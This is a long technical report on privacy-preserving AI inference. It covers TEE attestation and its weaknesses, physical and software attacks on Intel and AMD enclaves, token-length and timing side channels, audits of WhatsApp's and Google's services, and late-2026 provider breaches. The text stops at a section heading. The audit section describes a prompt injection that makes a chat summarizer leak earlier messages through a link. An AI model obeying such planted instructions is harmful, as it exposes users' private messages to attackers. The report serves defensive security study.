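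The user also has to trust the software that does the checking. Meta makes the WhatsApp app and Apple makes the iPhone's operating system, so each company writes the program that decides whether its own servers are trustworthy. Either company could release an update that skips the checks. WhatsApp users can export a report of what the app sent and the attestation it received for researchers to examine, but the same app creates the report and could falsify it. To detect this, someone would have to analyse the app itself or watch its network traffic.

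*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such services offer real privacy but weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the chip maker, the companies that run the relays and any system that monitors for abuse. It cites the lawsuit in which the *New York Times* obtained an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats. A provider whose servers worked as Meta and Apple describe would have no old chats to hand over.

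A court could instead order the provider to start recording. The provider would have to change the software, and phones would reject the new version unless it appeared in the log. Researchers might find the change there, though perhaps only after weeks.

### How much speed the protection costs

*OpenPcc* compares its prototype with an unprotected service that has the same structure. Both ran Llama 3 8B on the same machine, using one H100. The researchers tested 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and number of simultaneous requests (1 to 64).

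The protection increased the time to the first token by a median of 6.73%, and by less than 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations. The increase was greatest, at 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, because the prompt needed so little computation that the fixed overhead made up a larger share of the total time. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens, the time rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, or less than 1%. Text generation slowed by a median of 3.78%.

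Attestation took about two seconds, much longer than any other security step. But the device can reuse the result for up to five minutes, so if it sent 100 requests in that time, attestation would add an average of about 22 milliseconds per request. Checking the signed statement took 1.5 milliseconds, and encrypting a request took a tiny fraction of that.

This overhead is much lower than that of encrypted computation. OpenPcc generated 88 tokens per second for a single user on one H100, about 50 times as fast as Bel-0 running a model of the same size on eight newer GPUs. Users of a public service would experience longer delays than the test measured, because the researchers ran the device, the gateway and the model on one physical machine, with no relay or internet connection between them. The test also didn't cover models that need several GPUs, where encrypting the links between the chips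 could add overhead.

Agents may lose more time to the rule against keeping data. An ordinary service can keep the KV cache between steps, so it doesn't have to reprocess the agent's whole history. Meta discards the cache with each request, and OpenPcc wipes it before the response leaves the server. If each of 100 steps adds 200 tokens to the history, a server that keeps the cache processes 20,000 tokens in total, while one that discards it processes about one million.

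The extra work would take about 40 seconds of GPU time over the whole task at roughly 24,000 tokens per second, the rate OpenPcc reached with its largest batch. A larger model would need more time. A provider could save most of this time by keeping the cache inside the protected machine until the task ended. But *OpenPcc* cites research in which attackers reconstructed prompts from such caches, so an intruder who broke into the machine during a long task could recover everything the agent had read so far.

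## Laboratory attacks on protected hardware and encrypted traffic

Confidential computing depends on processors that hide data from whoever runs the machine. Since 2025, researchers have defeated this protection on Intel and AMD server processors with devices that cost as little as $50, and in some cases with software alone. An attacker can also infer what a user is doing from the size, timing or destination of encrypted traffic, without breaking the encryption.

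### How a device on the memory bus gets around encryption

In a protected virtual machine, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules over wires called the memory bus, and decrypts it when it comes back. Someone who opens the server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and record or alter the encrypted traffic. The rules that keep the cloud company's software out of the virtual machine do not protect the memory bus.

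Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, trace the weakness to the move of TEEs from PCs to servers. Intel's version for PCs supported 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. To support a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some of the earlier protections, and the encryption became deterministic:

*c* = *E*(*key*, *address*, *value*)

Here *E* is the encryption function and *c* is the ciphertext that crosses the bus. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stored a 1 at some address when a dinner guest accepted and a 0 when the guest declined, an observer who learned what one ciphertext meant could recognize it every time without the key. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's PC version resisted such attacks because it varied the calculation with every write.

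Server TEEs also don't guarantee freshness, which means that memory holds the latest value written to it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker blocks a write, the old value remains and still decrypts correctly.

### Which processors the attacks affected

Four attacks exploit these gaps. Intel SGX protects individual programs, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

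| Attack | Published | Server memory | Protection affected | Cost of equipment | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | $50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same data |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
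| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | Makes new data disappear, so old data remains |

Among Intel servers, Battering RAM and WireTap affected only third-generation Xeons with the older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. It also worked on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a new feature that hides encrypted data from the host's software. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues needed only second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

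DDRop is the first attack to alter what DDR5 memory stores, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On TDX, the researchers used it to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the host can read its memory as plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation unchanged. The switch to debug mode worked only in TDX's default mode, but DDRop could forge an attestation even in the stricter optional mode.

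TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's operating system or the software that manages its virtual machines. The company that runs the servers has this control, but a burglar in a data centre rarely would.

### What a forged attestation would allow

A forged attestation could expose anyone whose device accepts it, while reading one server's memory exposes the people whose requests reach that server. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel-certified key from a fully updated machine with the highest trust status, and could then sign reports for machines with no TEE. In one test, they ran a chat interface for a language model without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they could present evidence from a different computer as their own.

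If an agent user's device connected to such a machine, it would find a valid signature and a software hash that appeared in the transparency log, and would then encrypt the user's calendar and messages for a server that could record everything. DDRop achieves the same result without stealing a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a back door and replaces the stored hash of its software with the hash of a trusted program, and Intel's firmware then signs the false report.

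A device can also connect to the wrong machine because attestation identifies the software a server runs but not where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attacks that divert a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems, which casts doubt on Meta's practice of including a hash of the encryption key in the signed report, at least when an attacker already controls a compromised machine.

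One defence is to accept only specific processors in known locations. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such checks. Meta already logs the identities of its approved machines. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, reports that Meta says WhatsApp's set-up blocks impersonation. Meta did not dispute that an attacker could extract secrets from a machine.

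### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such attacks are outside the protection it offers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. In December 2025, however, AMD announced updates as an extra layer of defence against a flaw that also required physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

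The difference may arise partly because AMD could correct that flaw with new firmware, whereas the encryption method that TEE.fail exploits is built into the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change this in existing processors. Servers already in use will therefore remain exposed until their owners replace the processors with ones that encrypt memory differently.

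According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, the chip makers' position assumes that the company housing the server will not attack the hardware. SEV-SNP does not require trust in the company that manages the virtual machines, but in most clouds the same company does both. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers and mainly worries about remote intruders or a dishonest administrator. *TEE Anchor* adds that guarded data centres are harder to attack than machines controlled by unknown parties.

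Excluding physical attacks is less reasonable when the product is meant to protect users from the company that runs it. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware should withstand. With WhatsApp, the ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, is most concerned about an insider at Meta, since end-to-end encryption is supposed to mean that users don't have to trust the company at all.

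### When the provider owns the machines

A provider with its own data centres meets every condition for these attacks, because it controls the software and can send a technician to the rack. De Meulemeester and colleagues estimate that someone can install their device in minutes, after which the attack runs entirely in software. They also consider contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a company to give them access.

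Government access is a particular problem for the published designs. Court-ordered recording software would have to appear in the transparency log, but an interposer would leave the published software unchanged, so researchers examining the log would find no sign of it.

The provider would still find it hard to spy on many people this way. Each interposer affects one server, and a large service has thousands. Anonymous routing also makes it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to a server with an interposer. Secretly modifying enough servers would involve many employees, any of whom could report it. Unless users' devices check a list of approved machines, forging attestations would make spying on many people easier, because the provider could use the key from one machine to sign attestations for others.

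Apple's original Private Cloud Compute servers use Apple's own chips, which none of the four attacks targeted, and Apple inspects and seals the machines. Its newer service in Google's data centres relies partly on Intel TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop broke. Apple's hardware ledger and its two independent roots of trust should expose a forged report from an unregistered machine. But they may not expose an interposer fitted to a registered machine, because the machine's chips would still be genuine and its ledger entry correct.

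Apple's control over the surrounding software may help more in that case. Apple also bars administrators from the host's software and firmware, so an insider at Google would have to bypass those restrictions as well as open the server. This should make an attack like DDRop considerably harder, but Apple does not discuss attacks on the memory bus in its description of the service, and no one has published a test of such attacks against it.

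### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks need no physical access, so chip makers cannot exclude them as physical attacks. *Fabricked* (2026) exploited the way AMD processors route data between their components when a server starts. A malicious cloud company could use it to read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*. *Mior* (September 2026) described another routing attack with similar consequences. The attack leaves critical memory protections switched off even though the processor's start-up checks succeed.

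*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives each signing key from this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker with the secret can make an outdated machine appear fully updated. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. These results matter for Meta's Private Processing because it runs on AMD processors, although the researchers did not attack the service itself.

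*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead inferred language-model prompts from how a protected virtual machine used memory. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and different words lead to different places in the table. The cloud company could observe which parts of memory the tokenizer used and infer the words without decrypting anything. The researchers demonstrated this with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on a recent Intel server.

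Developers can prevent this kind of leak by writing programs whose memory use doesn't depend on the private text. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends this approach, and AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the attack techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's protection. Both leave prevention to whoever writes the software inside the TEE. An AI service's tokenizer can therefore reveal prompts to the host even when the attestation is genuine and every component is up to date.

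### What streamed answers reveal

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters but generally not how many there are. Suppose an agent answers "The next free evening is Friday" in six tokens, and encryption adds 40 bytes to each:

| Token | The | next | free | evening | is | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length with preceding space | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
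| Encrypted size in bytes | 43 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 43 | 47 |

Someone watching the network can subtract 40 from each size and recover the token lengths. Many sentences fit the pattern 3, 5, 5, 8, 3, 7, but a language model can guess which are likely, especially from a long answer in a familiar style. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used this method to accurately reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

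The time between tokens can also reveal information. Many services speed up a large model by having a smaller one guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks. Predictable text arrives faster because more guesses are right. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr used these timing differences to distinguish topics such as medical advice and coding help with more than 90% precision on open-source systems.

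Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used packet sizes and timing to detect conversations about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers sent 100 versions of a question about it and more than 11,000 unrelated questions to 28 models from major providers, then trained software to tell the two groups of encrypted answers apart. For many models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

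That score alone doesn't show how well the attack would work for surveillance, because a sensitive topic is rare in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated performance with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, they could set the threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms and still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations. An internet provider or government could use such a detector to pick out a few people for closer attention, but would miss most conversations on the topic.

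The experiment covered one topic and single questions. It did not test long agent tasks, in which tool calls and repeated requests produce different traffic. More traffic gives an observer more data to analyze, but a mixture of topics could make each one harder to recognize.

Providers can add random padding to each message, group several tokens together or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures after the researchers contacted them. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to its streamed responses. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the length of each token, but the user would have to wait for the full text, and the answer's total length would still be visible.

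Normally only outsiders need traffic analysis, because an ordinary provider can read the conversation. With confidential computing or FHE, the provider's servers pass along encrypted messages that it cannot read, so the messages' size and timing become its best remaining source of information. A relay hides the user's address, but timing can help match the traffic entering the relay with the traffic leaving it. Auditors found this weakness in Google's service.

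### What an agent's browsing reveals

When the model runs at home, its answers are no longer streamed over the internet, but the agent still visits websites. An internet provider usually cannot see which page someone opens, but it can see the domain, such as a clinic's or newspaper's, and the time of the visit. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested what these domains and times reveal in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025).

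The researchers studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and reading sites. An agent typically visited between 70 and 140 domains per task, far more than most people would visit for one question. The researchers recorded which domains the agents visited, and when, for real search queries and for questions written for invented people. The attacker was a passive observer, such as an internet provider, who used a language model to guess the original request from this record.

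The researchers compared the guesses with the real requests by purpose, subject and other parts of their meaning, because an observer rarely needs the exact wording. The attack recovered more than 73% of the functional and subject information in the prompts. An observer who combined several sessions from the same invented person could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy. The attack still worked when some visits were missing from the record or unrelated traffic was mixed in.

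An agent's thoroughness helps the observer infer what the user asked. A person who wants to know about a rare illness might read two pages on a general health site, which reveals little. An agent might visit the sites of a patient association, three specialist clinics and a drug company within a minute. Its choice of sites depends closely on the question, and the short intervals between visits show that the visits belong to the same task.

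Jeong and colleagues also tested defences that limited the variety of sites or disguised the pattern of visits. These made the attack 29% less effective on average and barely reduced the quality of the agents' work. A user could hide the sites from the internet provider with a virtual private network, which sends all traffic through another company, but that company could then see the same pattern.

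The traits result is weaker evidence than the prompt result, because invented people may be more consistent than real ones. A family also shares an internet connection, so the observer would first have to work out whose agent made each visit. A personal agent that mostly reads local files would reveal much less than one that mostly searches the web.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

The experiments show that these attacks are possible under the researchers' conditions, not that anyone has used them against a deployed assistant. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that TEE.fail had been used outside the laboratory. But victims would be unlikely to notice an attack, because DDRop can restore the memory it changed, and someone who only watches encrypted traffic leaves no trace on the user's device or the provider's servers.

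## What outside auditors found

Attestation lets a phone identify the program a server is running, but someone still has to read that program to see whether it protects the data. Meta and Google paid security firms to do this for their confidential computing services. In WhatsApp's Private Processing, the auditors found flaws that would have let a Meta engineer read users' messages while the phone's checks still passed. Meta fixed most of these before launch.

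### Who paid and what the auditors examined

In February 2025, six consultants from Trail of Bits, an American security firm, spent a total of 12 working weeks reviewing Private Processing. They examined the design, the source code and machines on Meta's internal network (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). They assumed the attacker worked at Meta and could physically reach the servers.

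*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer review of the same system by NCC Group, another security firm. The reviewers worked mostly from the source code as it existed when they began. NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes that review.

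| | Trail of Bits on WhatsApp | NCC Group on WhatsApp | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Meta | Meta | Google |
| Period | February 2025, with checks on fixes in April and May | First half of 2025 | April to September 2025 |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days on fixes | 115 person-days | 100 person-days |
| Date of final report | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 8 November 2025 |
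| Flaws reported | 28 | 21 | 11 |
| Flaws listed as fixed | 16 | 16 | None |

A paying client decides what the auditors examine and whether the public can read the results, but it can also give them access to source code and internal machines that independent researchers could not reach. The WhatsApp reports came out about six months after Trail of Bits' main tests. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the firm's shorter account for developers, followed in April 2026. The public document on Google's service summarizes private reports that only Google received in full.

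### Flaws that left the attestation valid

Trail of Bits rated eight of its 28 findings as high severity. In one, a protected virtual machine read settings from its host during startup, after the processor had measured the software. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used these settings to load an extra program that copied users' messages. A user's phone would still have received a valid attestation report and connected, although Meta had promised that phones would refuse to connect to modified software. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and limits each value to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits or one of a few harmless symbols.

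The host also gave the virtual machine tables describing the available hardware, and the measurement left these out too. Hess and colleagues showed that a false table could make the virtual machine alter its own memory at a place the host chose. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker could have extracted messages or encryption keys this way. Meta introduced a new start-up program that compares the tables with a fingerprint included in the measurement.

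Another flaw let an attacker reuse old attestation reports. Someone who broke into a protected machine once could have copied its key and report, then used them to run a false server on ordinary hardware. Users' phones would have sent their messages to this server, although Meta had promised to process them only in protected hardware. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed a related problem: the machine replaced its keys every five minutes, but each key's certificate stayed valid for a year.

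Meta reduced the certificate's lifetime to 10 minutes. It also made each report include a random number from the phone, so an old report no longer works for a new connection. These changes did not prevent the diversion attacks that Muhammad Usama Sardar's team later described.

Phones also checked whether a server's AMD firmware was up to date, but they relied on the version number the firmware itself reported. Compromised old firmware could therefore have reported a newer version number. Meta now compares this number with the one in AMD's certificate, which the old firmware cannot forge. The software attack that extracts the root secret of AMD's Milan processors would defeat this check on those chips.

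The last of these flaws was in how phones checked the transparency log. They checked that Cloudflare had signed the software's fingerprint, but not which of Meta's logs it came from. An engineer could have registered harmful software in an unmonitored test log, where researchers watching the main log would have missed it. Phones now accept only a set of trusted logs. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that phones skipped the check if a server sent no proof that its software was in a log. Meta removed this exception, which a code comment had already marked for removal.

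### Flaws that could have singled out a user

Meta promises that nobody can direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. But in the version the auditors examined, phones got the encryption key for Meta's gateway from Meta, so Meta could have recognized a user by giving them a unique key. Both teams reported this, and phones now get the key from Fastly.

Hess and colleagues found another way to identify a user. The server that signs anonymous credentials could have given one user an invalid signature, then recognized that user when the credential failed. The server now has to prove that each signature is correct.

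An insider could still use a weaker method. They could send all traffic from one region to a single data centre, then compare when phones requested credentials with when those credentials were first used. Meta replied that this would become difficult once many people used the service. It also planned to change when phones fetch credentials, to make the two times harder to match.

### What Meta left open

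Trail of Bits reported 28 findings, of which Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight open. Two of the partly fixed findings were high severity. In one, phones accepted attestation from any genuine AMD processor, including processors whose stolen keys are available online. Meta responded by publishing a list of approved machines. But Meta records a machine's identity when the machine first joins the service, so the list cannot show whether someone tampered with the processor before then.

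Outsiders also could not rebuild Meta's programs from source code and compare the results. Hess and colleagues believed that a single engineer could have hidden malicious code so well that even Meta's own security staff would probably never find it. Meta has since automated its builds and begun recording where each component comes from. This helps Meta catch a dishonest employee, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the complete system.

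The auditors also found that, in certain error cases, WhatsApp's Android app wrote the server's response to logs that some Meta engineers could read. Meta kept such logs for 30 or 90 days. It replied that it relies on code review and on logging as little as possible. The finding had a low severity rating, but it shows that data can leak from the user's phone even when the server works as intended.

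Some of the open findings turned out to matter more than their ratings suggested. Trail of Bits warned that the tokenizer might reveal messages through the processor's cache. It gave this finding its lowest rating, informational, and Meta promised to follow the research. In 2026, *TDXRay* showed that prompts could be inferred from a tokenizer's memory use on an Intel server. The experiment did not cover WhatsApp's AMD machines, but it makes the warning harder to dismiss.

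### Where the two WhatsApp audits differed

The two firms found many of the same flaws but often rated them differently.

| Flaw | Trail of Bits' rating | NCC Group's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Settings left out of the measurement | High | Low |
| Firmware could misreport its version | High | Low |
| Phones accepted any genuine AMD processor | High | Low |
| Phones did not check which log or type of server a proof belonged to | High | Low |
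| Phones accepted old software with known flaws | Informational | Medium |
| Meta distributed the gateway's encryption key | Medium | Medium |
| Length of encrypted answers remained visible | Low | Informational |

Part of the difference comes from the rating systems. Trail of Bits rates a flaw's severity separately from the difficulty of exploiting it, while NCC Group combines the two. NCC Group gave the flaws involving firmware versions, AMD processors and logs a high score for impact. It thought the firmware and processor flaws would be hard to exploit, which lowered their overall ratings, but it did not determine how hard the log flaw would be.

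The teams disagreed more about the settings file. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group worried that someone could change network settings unnoticed, and they gave the flaw a low score for impact as well. Trail of Bits worked out how an attacker could use the same file to run their own program. A company that had commissioned only the NCC Group audit might have considered the flaw minor.

NCC Group also found problems that Trail of Bits did not list. The host could attach unnecessary network cards to the virtual machine, which created another route by which data could leak. Also, someone who joined a group chat late could not read earlier messages, but could post a prompt injection that made the summarizer put the contents of those messages into a web link. Anyone who clicked the link would have sent the contents to the newcomer's server. Meta blocked the network cards and made links in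 summaries unclickable.

### Companies outside the scope of the audits

Neither team examined Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log or the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The main deterrent against either company helping Meta spy on someone would be the damage to that company's reputation.

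AMD keeps a copy of the secret used to derive each processor's signing keys. Someone who stole these secrets, or persuaded AMD to cooperate, could forge attestation reports. AMD's certificates last seven years, and AMD cannot revoke the certificate for an individual processor's key. NVIDIA does not publicly document how its attestation works.

Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the transparency log identified Meta's processors. Two months after the date of their report, the TEE.fail researchers broke AMD's protection with a physical attack. A list of approved processors helps against attacks that use a machine elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a Meta technician from attacking a listed machine. Hess and colleagues were more cautious, warning that AMD's protection does not cover advanced physical attacks and recommending seals or similar measures to make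 tampering visible. They did not test any physical attacks.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's system protects users well against malicious insiders, but not against Google as a whole. With WhatsApp, the user's phone checks the server's attestation report itself. In the Google system that NCC Group reviewed, the phone instead encrypts its request so that it can be decrypted with a key Google holds. Google's servers can use this key only after Borg Prime, the company's central system for managing servers, has checked their attestation. If Google configured Borg Prime to approve a modified server, that server could copy users' requests, and the only remaining protection would be the relay that hides users' addresses.

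That relay can also fail to hide who sent a request. A phone first identifies itself to Google to get an anonymous credential, then sends its request through Cloudflare or Fastly. If only one phone asked for a credential shortly before a request arrived, Google could infer whose request it was. Connecting takes four steps, and each one narrows the period in which the matching request could arrive.

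When many users are online, their request times overlap, which makes matching harder. But unusual behaviour, such as regularly uploading large documents or always sending two requests together, can still identify someone. An agent would probably be easier to recognize than a person asking one question, because it sends a long series of requests that keep growing.

NCC Group rated timing attacks a medium risk and hard to exploit, but still considered them the most prominent threat to users' privacy because a single insider might carry one out unnoticed. Google replied that the risk was theoretical and that traffic from other users makes requests difficult to match. NCC Group understood that Google was also developing a countermeasure.

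The auditors found weaknesses in how Google's software sets up encrypted sessions and checks attestation:

- The two sides did not confirm that they had seen the same complete exchange of messages, which might let an attacker interfere with it. Google was designing a fix.
- A function that links attestation to the encrypted session reported success even if it had no valid attestation to check. NCC Group called this fragile, although other parts of the software should prevent the situation.
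- The software's checks on certificates from Android phones were also fragile and possibly insecure.

Anderson and colleagues describe considerable gaps in their review, although they claim full coverage of several components. The review excluded the phone apps and the platform based on AMD's memory encryption. The consultants had no direct access to the system that records crashes, so Google demonstrated over a shared screen that a crash did not save the contents of memory. They could not confirm Google's claim that only three programs handle users' raw data, and they checked more than 370 connections to other services only briefly.

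Outsiders could not fill these gaps, because only Google and the auditors it admitted could verify whether someone had compromised the system. Google promised further audits, rewards for researchers who report flaws, and a way for experts to inspect the attestation evidence.

### Apple's published software and rewards

Apple relies more on independent researchers, who can study its published programs and earn rewards for reporting flaws. They can choose what to examine and can check each new version, whereas a commissioned audit ends on a fixed date.

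The programme has produced at least one important result, the flaw for which Apple paid the founder of the software company Sentry $150,000. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems Apple has missed. But nobody can tell from one reward how many researchers have examined the system or which parts they haven't checked. An audit report at least lists what the auditors examined, and auditors usually have more of the source code than Apple publishes.

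Meta both pays for audits and runs a research programme with rewards. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta give researchers tools for running its virtual machines on rented cloud servers and comparing them with the log. They also wanted Meta to set a maximum delay for publishing new software, and to have an independent reviewer examine any version it had to keep secret for longer.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

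Hess and colleagues found no indication that, in the version they examined, Meta could read users' data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about the software. Their findings are stronger evidence than Meta's own description because both teams read the source code and checked many of the fixes.

But Meta was still changing the system while the auditors worked, and Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the launched version may differ from the one they saw. In April 2025, they found that phones accepted logged software for up to 90 days. By the time Trail of Bits finished checking Meta's fixes, the limit for virtual machines was three weeks. The later version was safer, but an update can also introduce a new flaw.

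Even if nothing had changed, users would have trouble confirming that the running service matches the code the auditors read. A phone can confirm that a program's fingerprint is in the log, but someone outside Meta would have to rebuild the program from the source code and get the same fingerprint to show that the two match. They can't do this because the build information is incomplete.

New features can also undermine an auditor's reasoning. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider prompt injection a serious risk, because the model could only summarize messages and had no access to sensitive functions. Meta has since added web search to Private Processing, so planted instructions could now make the model send private information out of the protected machine.

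## Security failures in running services

In November 2026, security failures came to light in AI services that were handling real users' requests. Attackers broke into servers at Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that run models in protected hardware, and a researcher reported a weakness in the encryption used by Venice, which resells access to such models. Phala had left the hardware protection off, NEAR AI ran flawed software inside the protected hardware, and Venice handled an important key outside it. Unlike the laboratory attacks, none of these failures required anyone to open a server or defeat a chip's encryption.

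### HD Moore's test with planted secrets

The month's largest study covered AI services in general, most of which do not use protected hardware. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, described it in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services.

According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the secrets included keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, which was sent to one provider. If someone later tried a key or opened a link, Moore could tell which prompt it came from and which provider had received that prompt.

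The test revealed break-ins at three providers, none of which had noticed. The earliest began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker copied every prompt Moore's team sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys within hours. The copied prompts included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

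Some of the copied prompts came with a request for zero data retention (ZDR), but a promise not to store prompts doesn't stop an intruder from copying them as they arrive.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace that offers models at the lowest price logged the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One in France manually tried passwords that had been planted in the prompts. One planted key reached the marketplace through a routing company that had forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

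A Chinese AI company, which Moore does not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention (ZDR) or no data collection. Some of the prompts had gone to American companies that host its models.

On November 24, the Chinese company MiniMax acknowledged similar behaviour. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese overview of the incidents, reports that MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax turned this off on the routes it had identified and deleted the stored links. It reported no sign that outsiders had received prompts or answers, but Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised people who had used three of them to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked.

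Automatic scanning can do harm even if no person reads the prompt, because many shared documents open for anyone who has the link. In one case, people seem to have seen a prompt. Twenty-four days after Moore's team sent it, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

The test detects a leak only when someone uses a secret. It would have missed a thief who read a user's calendar but didn't use the keys, so there were at least three break-ins.

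### OpenRouter removes three providers

OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many companies that run models. On November 22, 2026, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. Each endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter said the findings did not show a breach of its own systems.

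The company plans to run tests like Moore's regularly and to check whether providers pass requests on to others. That may be a large job, because Moore's team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026) cites a post on X and says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

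OpenRouter's customers can limit their requests to zero-data-retention endpoints or exclude providers that may keep data. Opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. Dragos recommends choosing the provider directly and avoiding resale marketplaces, because every intermediary can read the full prompt and answer. It also suggests that developers plant fake keys in their own prompts to detect theft.

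### Phala: protection switched off

Phala runs models only in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are meant to keep an intruder from reading the prompts. The attacker got past Phala's outer defences through a monitoring dashboard that the TEE did not cover. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE's protection was not in force.

Moore's planted secrets showed that someone was reading prompts, and Phala then published incident reports. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported the underlying problem: real users' traffic was passing through Phala software left in bypass mode.

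The breach exposed requests that customers had reason to think even Phala could not read. Phala also lost most of its private inference traffic. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after November 11.

### NEAR AI: flawed software inside the protection

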